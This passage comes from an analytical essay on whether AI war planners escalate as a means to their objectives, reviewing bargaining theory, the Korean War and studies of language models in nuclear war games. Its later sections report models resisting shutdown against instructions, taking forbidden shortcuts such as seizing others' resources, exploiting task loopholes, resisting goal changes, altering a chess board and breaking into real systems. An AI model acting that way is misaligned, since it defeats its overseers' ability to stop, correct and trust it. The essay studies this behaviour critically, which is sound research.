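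In this respect the planner is more extreme than Mearsheimer's states, which expand only when the benefits exceed the costs and risks. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq on those grounds. He thought containment would be much cheaper, and he predicted that an invasion would push Iran and North Korea to work harder on nuclear weapons. That prediction is about how others react, so even the leading offensive realist would want a good estimate of *q* before approving plan D. In a draft article, Mearsheimer (2024) also warned that modern wars tend to escalate beyond political control.

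The planner's deadline gives it less reason than a great power has to seek dominance, though. A state expects to live among its rivals indefinitely, so it has reason to secure a lead now against dangers decades away. A planner with a 90-day order gains nothing from dominating the region after the 90 days are up. Red's goal is also already clear to it. Uncertainty about intentions matters more with the neutral country, which might let Red use its port next month. The planner therefore has a reason to seize the port even if the neutral country doesn't want the island.

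### Why a deal should beat a war

James Fearon thought that neither school had explained war properly. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from fighting, but fighting is expensive, and states could avoid the expense by agreeing at the start to the settlement the war would probably produce.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so any division that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ, as fractions of what is at stake, both sides prefer to fighting any deal that gives A a share between

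*p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ.

The result assumes that the states are not risk-seeking and can divide what they are fighting over. The island order violates both conditions, because half an island scores the same as none. But Fearon points out that side payments can make almost any dispute divisible. Nothing else affects the score of a planner with only the island order, so if its designers let it propose treaties, it should be willing to give Red the fishing grounds, the shipping rights and any amount of Blue's money in return for the island. Blue's government may find those terms nearly as alarming as plan D.

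Rational states can still go to war for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to exaggerate. Compagnoni's two AI commanders, which compare forces instead of fighting, would have this problem, since each could get better terms by overstating its forces. Honest disclosure can also weaken a state's position. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians thought, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

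The other reason matters more for the three subgoals. States may see a deal that suits them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.75. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55. To remove the temptation to attack, a deal would have to give each side at least $55, but there is only $100 to share. Both would prefer an even split to a fight that they start simultaneously, but neither can rely on the other to respect the split.

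A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose control of the waters around the island is worth 1 a year, and each future year counts for 90% of the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. Blue would win a war today with probability 0.7, but with probability only 0.4 from next year, when Red's new fleet is ready. Blue's losses from fighting would be worth 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If Blue waits, Red can concede everything this year, which is worth 1. After that, Red needs to offer only what Blue could expect from fighting, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 in total, or 0.2 a year. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so Blue attacks.

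A permanent promise of 0.6 a year would be worth 6 to Blue and would suit Red too, if Red would also lose 2 from a war. But once the fleet is ready, Red has no reason to honour the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not necessarily because it expects an invasion.

This gives the usefulness premise a better foundation than a general liking for power. Destroying Red's missile bases is valuable because it makes Red's promises unnecessary. Territory can be valuable for the same reason, since conceding strategic land makes the next demand harder to resist. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly for that reason, and Finland and the Soviet Union fought a war with heavy losses. If someone, such as an ally with ships in the strait, could enforce Red's promises, the planner would have much less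 reason to disarm Red. The planner's deadline also removes some of that reason, because a new fleet that reaches Red next year doesn't matter to a 90-day order, though the advantage of striking first matters from day 1.

### Bargaining between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have human-level abilities and their own goals. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments help explain why the two sides might clash, but most clashes do not become wars, so Goldstein asks what would prevent a bargain.

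He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and they would have no earlier war to learn from. He also expects AI systems to grow stronger quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps. People would then have little reason to trust an AI's promise to keep today's terms, because it could soon demand better ones. Some bargains would also shift power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so compromise is difficult even when both sides want peace.

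An AI war planner has no government or army of its own and is not bargaining with humanity, but Blue and Red could still disagree about the odds. If neither can tell how much the other's AI has improved its forces, their estimates of *p* may differ so much that no deal seems acceptable to both.

Goldstein's discussion of how wars stay limited applies more directly. In his example game, both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents manage to keep a war limited without talking by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a river, a border, the shore of an island or the line between conventional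 and nuclear weapons.

Plan A is the only plan that does not cross the shoreline. The planner would treat the shoreline as a limit only if its model of Red included the significance Red attaches to it, and a simulation that counts ships and missiles may leave that out. In that case, the planner would underestimate retaliation for the steps that Red regards as changing the kind of war being fought.

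### Korea in the autumn of 1950

The Korean War is a historical test case. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United Nations called on its members to help repel the attack. General MacArthur's landing at Inchon on 15 September cut off much of the North Korean army, and within about two weeks UN forces had retaken Seoul. They could then stop at the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, or go on to destroy the rest of the army and remove the government that had ordered the invasion. The military case for going on was the usual one for disarming an enemy, that it might otherwise rebuild and attack again.

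American officials understood that the gain depended on how China and the Soviet Union reacted. MacArthur's instructions of 27 September allowed operations in North Korea only if neither country had sent in major forces, announced that it would, or threatened to oppose him there. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. On a plain reading, this was a threat of the kind the instructions described, but American officials largely dismissed it as a bluff. American troops crossed in force on 9 October. Six days later, at Wake Island, MacArthur told President Truman that intervention was very unlikely and that no more than 60,000 Chinese troops could cross the Yalu River.

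Chinese troops began crossing on 19 October. They attacked within a week, then broke off. On 24 November MacArthur launched what he hoped would be the final offensive. By then China had roughly 300,000 men in Korea. They drove the UN forces back below the parallel and took Seoul on 4 January 1951. The war lasted until July 1953 and ended with the front line near the prewar border.

So the reaction cancelled the gain, and the American estimates were badly wrong about both the likelihood of intervention and its size. We can't tell from one war what the right estimate was, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the mistake fits Fearon's account closely. China had an obvious motive to bluff, so its warning was not very credible. The army moving up to the Yalu was the best proof that China was serious, and China hid it because surprise was more useful than persuading the Americans. Truman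 said publicly that he had no intention of carrying the war into China, but Chinese leaders could not rely on that promise once a hostile army stood on their border.

The comparison with stopping at the parallel is less certain. Some historians who have worked with Chinese sources argue that Mao was already leaning towards intervention before the Americans crossed. If so, crossing added less risk than the sequence of events suggests, just as bombing Red's capital would add little risk if seizing the port had already brought in Red's allies.

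The American objective was not fixed either. Jay Pasquarette argues in Military Strategy Magazine (2025) that the success at Inchon hid the lack of clear policy aims and let the mission grow. On 7 October the UN General Assembly endorsed the aim of a unified Korea. An optimizer ordered to unify the country by force would score 0 if it stopped at the parallel, so it would cross whatever the risk of Chinese intervention, as long as some chance of success remained. An order to keep Seoul in friendly hands for 90 days from 7 October would have expired in the first week of January 1951, just as Chinese troops took the city.

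## Whether AI models behave as the argument predicts

The optimizer premise, that the system chooses as an optimizer would, is the easiest of the six to test, because anyone can put a language model in charge of an imaginary country and see what it does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. (These countries are also called Red and Blue, but the game has no island.) In the first crisis, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, despite some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, designed for battlefield use, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

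The argument about war planners would predict roughly this, since weapons are more useful to a player with something to achieve. League and Dawson suggest, only as a hypothesis, that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets and not from a tendency the model learned in training and brings to any crisis. They say the few runs of each crisis can't separate the two explanations. More runs of the same model wouldn't be enough either, because they would all share its biases.

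Ordering Red to settle the dispute on its own terms gives the model an objective, but it also suggests what kind of story the model is in. In most histories and novels, a leader with such orders ends up fighting. A model that only wrote a plausible continuation of the story would also escalate in the third crisis, without working out whether nuclear weapons would help.

### What the training text could explain

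Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to their training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors discuss how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore get a one-sided picture. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but admit that reasoning about how models weigh such things is very uncertain.

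Some evidence supports the argument's predictions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, summarise an earlier war game in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues compared five models. A version of GPT-4 escalated most. It had not undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that rewards answers people prefer, so it was the model closest to the raw training text.

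*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models crises that differed only in which country was deciding. Seven of the eight chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when the country was North Korea. Since only the country's name changed, the difference must come from what the models associate with it. Varying the advice by country could still be sound, because real countries have different options, but Jensen and colleagues say their design can't show whether it is.

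Models can also repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model played out the Cuban Missile Crisis 60 times, and 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. So training text doesn't always push a model towards war. The outcome may depend more on which past crisis the new one resembles.

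Training text can't be the whole explanation, though, because models presumably trained on much of the same text play differently. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scored models on how they played five simple games, including Chicken, in which each player can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Two dimensions captured 69% of the differences between models, which the paper interprets as how competitive a model is and how much it trusts its opponent. Every model played under the same rules and payoffs, so these differences come from the models' dispositions.

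### Payne's nuclear tournament

Much of this debate draws on an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions. Payne numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Returning to prewar positions was 0, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125, and a tactical nuclear strike was 450.

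League and Dawson write that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his games. The paper and the university's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), both give that figure, and they give the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or deployments. That is 20 of the 21 games, and the exception must be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 on Payne's scale in 40 turns. The figure for tactical use may still be somewhat too high, because Payne counts any action at 450 or above, and two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities, which a player can make without firing anything.

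Jensen and colleagues seem to have found far more restraint. Their models answered single questions and chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model. But Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 10% chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96.

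The comparison is rough, because moves in a crisis aren't independent and most of the benchmark's nuclear answers were threats. But it shows how a model that almost always declines to use nuclear weapons could still use them at some point in nearly every long war.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory went to the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat against cities counted as a much milder threat until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, and in full after that, so using one could make later threats more valuable. The models were given the results of earlier turns, so even one with no warlike disposition might have inferred which actions gained territory.

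The scoring also bears on Payne's most quoted finding, that no model ever made a concession. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender. The closest the models came was returning to prewar positions, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

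The rules offer a simpler explanation. A player lost ground in proportion to the gap between its action's value and its opponent's. If the opponent chose an action worth 100, staying at 0 left a gap of 100, and a symbolic concession at −5 widened it to 105. The game continued even if both players proposed a ceasefire. It ended only when one side gained a decisive lead or surrendered, both sides launched all-out nuclear war at the same time, or the turn limit was reached. Conceding could help only by persuading the opponent to ease off on a later turn. Payne's players had no settlement to aim for, unlike the island planner, which could consider plan N, the treaty on fishing and shipping.

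### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. The median of the highest actions GPT-5.2 reached in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline.

An optimizer playing for territory would have escalated in the open-ended games as well. GPT-5.2 noted that it was losing ground but kept choosing restraint, which counts against the optimizer premise, or at least against the idea that territory was its only objective. Payne guesses that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that certain defeat could overcome. Panda and Reddie report this hypothesis almost backwards, as one about training that makes models escalate. Some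 of the preference seems to have remained under the deadline. The model reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen lower levels, 950 and 725, and a random accident built into the simulation raised the choice to 1,000.

However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games. The open-ended games were about reassuring allies or a rising power challenging a declining one. The games with deadlines were about a race for minerals, fear of a nuclear first strike, a threat to overthrow the government and a military standoff. The first-strike prompt told players that success required "decisive nuclear action". The overthrow prompt mentioned the nuclear taboo and then said that all options must be considered. A model that responded to such hints would have escalated with or without a deadline, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the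 effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Claude and Gemini also barely reacted. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200.

The mineral race is the most useful of the four for judging the argument, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would get the whole concession. The island order is similar, with an all-or-nothing outcome decided on a fixed date. In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

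An optimizer would have done the same, since restraint was sure to score 0. The model's stated reasoning also follows the pattern the argument predicts. It identifies the objective, notes that nothing milder will achieve it and picks the action that might. This is the tournament's best example of a model choosing destruction as a means, but it is only one game, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. Payne's results give reason to doubt that they were, because in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 analysed its position just as well but did not act on the analysis.

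### A game with the payoffs written out

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoids the problem of the stories with a much simpler experiment. In each period, models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, peace, both sides attacking, and doing nothing while the other side attacked.

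In the basic version, two players didn't know how long the game would last. One variation added a third player, another gave the game an announced length of ten periods, and the last let the players send public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. The shares for individual models can be calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

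| Games ending in war | Unknown length | Third player | Ten periods announced | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The table supports both explanations. In the first column, the payoffs are the same for every model but the share of wars ranges from 0% to 95%, so disposition matters a great deal. The bottom row of models shows that the most peaceful one goes to war every time once it is told when the game will end. Every version of the game actually stopped after ten periods, so the announcement changed only the information the players had. This makes it a cleaner test of an end date than Payne's, and the result is evidence against the idea that putting a date on a war aim will make a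 planner less likely to go to war.

The models often gave a standard argument called backward induction. In period ten there is no future to protect, so both sides attack. Both sides know this, so neither has a reason to wait in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Gemini worked through these steps and concluded that attacking at once was the only rational plan.

That argument works if only the final outcome counts, but the prompt doesn't say whether it does. Suppose instead that each period counts and the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two players who keep the peace for nine periods and both attack in the tenth earn 9 × 3 + 2 = 29 each. Attacking a peaceful opponent in the first period earns only 4, because the attack ends the game, and waiting until the ninth earns 8 × 3 + 4 = 28. A player who expects the other to hold out until the last period should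 do the same. The textbook argument is about games that continue after an attack, and this one doesn't. The models may have reasoned correctly from one reading of the prompt, or they may have recognised a familiar exercise and repeated its solution, and we can't tell which from the war rate alone.

These games also provide little evidence about subgoals. The prompt ranks attacking a passive opponent as the best outcome, so a model that attacks is pursuing its objective directly and doesn't need to discover that violence is useful for something else. The games test whether models follow a stated ranking, and the models did follow it when the deadline was known.

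Letting players exchange messages cut the share of games with a war from 65% to 42.5%, although promises were not binding. In one game, a GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. Only one side attacked in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, compared with 25 of the 52 wars in the version without them. Some players evidently took advantage of the other side's restraint, which is an example of Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce.

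### Costs, wording and chance

The single-objective premise requires a planner to ignore every harm that its objective leaves out. Language models don't seem to do this by default. In *The Prompt War* (2025), Chupilkin asked models whether to intervene militarily in 640 short scenarios and ran each one 100 times. Domestic support and the probability of success raised the likelihood of intervention most. International condemnation, military deaths, civilian deaths and economic damage each lowered it by about half as much.

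The figure of a half depends on how severe the losses were in the scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much a model values a life. It does show that models take account of deaths when deciding for a state, whereas the island planner gives them no weight. Models might give deaths less weight if the prompt contained only an order to win. A closing window of opportunity had a significant effect only in combination with other factors, which fits poorly with the idea that a deadline alone makes models aggressive.

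Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the objective. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from Rivera's war game with one small model, Mistral-7B. The model played eight countries, each with its own history and objectives, for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter scored every action, from −2 for peace talks and similar steps to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
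|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make word choice much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request for thoughts on de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and nuclear actions disappeared from the ten runs that used it. The countries' objectives were the same throughout. A system that chose purely by those objectives would have had reason to change its plans only if thinking about de-escalation had revealed a better way to achieve them.

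A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Near zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely one. If escalation had been this model's preferred plan, a low temperature should have produced more of it. Instead, the score fell by almost half, which suggests that much of the escalation came from unlikely choices. This is only weak evidence, because a model's most likely words don't necessarily reflect its preferred plan.

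Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, which is an obvious gap for military users. A planner that escalates less might be making better decisions, or it might lose the island. Mistral-7B is also much smaller than the models that armed forces use in 2026. Elbaum and Panter chose it partly because it had little safety training, which they expected would make its escalation harder to reduce.

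*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in newer models. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and other parties in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Wording about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back to about its earlier level. The game also offered a peaceful way to acquire territory, which an optimizer trying to acquire Greenland might be expected to look for. The United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9% of games, and only three of the eight models ever achieved this.

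The models' answers vary by chance more than any of these averages suggest. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and the models chose the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An optimizer with a fixed ranking of the options would choose the same one every time unless options tied. Some variation is normal because the models ran at a high temperature, but a staff that asks its planner once may still get one of several answers the planner could have given.

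### Tests of the subgoals themselves

Outside war games, researchers have tested directly for the convergent subgoals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a benchmark of 76 tasks based on the classic list of these subgoals. A second model judges whether each response shows one of them. Because the result depends on the judge, the paper also measures how often two judges agree. Other tests avoid relying on a judge by letting a model act in a working computer environment and recording what it does.

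Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put leading models in charge of a simulated computer system and watched for attempts to gain resources, escape oversight or avoid termination beyond what the job required. After correcting for errors by the automated judge, they estimated that this happened in 0% to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low figures aren't due to an inability to detect it. They more often found models exploiting loopholes in how a task was specified and resisting changes to their goals. Azarm and Wei distinguish resistance to new goals from power-seeking, but it is one of Bostrom's five convergent subgoals, and it is more worrying than power-seeking in a planner whose government may call off the war.

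Tests of shutdown resistance have had the most publicity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes a test in which models were told they would be shut down while they were solving a series of maths problems. Some interfered with the shutdown, in certain cases after explicit instructions not to. This resembles what Omohundro expected of his chess robot, but the models had also been told to finish the problems, and it wasn't always clear which instruction took priority. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko review this work in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) and write that a follow-up analysis traced much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions and details of the prompt.

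Their own experiment comes closest to testing whether models choose subgoals as means to an end. They gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut, such as taking resources that belonged to someone else or interfering with a planned shutdown. Each task had eight versions, which varied one condition at a time, such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether anyone was watching or how much was at stake. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for about two-thirds of those 86 runs.

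Stressing that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the approved route, so that a model could finish only by breaking the rule, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version. The task and the rule stayed the same and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed, so imitation is a much less natural explanation here than in the war games. *Lessons from a Chimp* mentions a similar pattern in chess, where models altered the board more often after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. In the Claude incidents of 2026, models broke into real systems while pursuing an assigned exercise, and these break-ins also look like means to an end.

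The models in this study were far from strict optimizers. A system that cared only about finishing the task, and knew how, would have taken the shortcut nearly every time in the blocked version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran that version 210 times. Even if all 86 shortcuts in the study had happened there, the models would have kept to the rule and left the task unfinished in most of those runs, though some may not have found the shortcut.

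### Telling means from imitation

League and Dawson want the next experiment to use one fixed version of one model in a single crisis. Half the runs would assign the players a goal and half would let them set their own, and the players would either choose moves from a menu or write their own. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. The experiment should show whether assigning an objective causes escalation, but not why, since an order could still cue the model to tell a war story.

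Borrowing the blocked route from *Instrumental Choices* would help show whether a model chooses destruction as a means to its objective. In the island example, suppose one version of the prompt puts the island within range of the missiles on Red's mainland, and another puts it just out of range. The order, the enemy and the available plans are the same in both, but destroying the bases helps only in the first. A model that chooses destruction as a means should attack the bases much less often in the second version. A model that attacks equally often in both is probably following the script of a war, as Drinkall's models may have been when they bombed hospitals.

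The result would apply only to the system tested. If Blue's staff used a simulation to pick the best of the same model's drafts, the combined system could attack the bases exactly when doing so helped, even if the model alone attacked them every time or hardly ever. None of these experiments tested a planner built that way.
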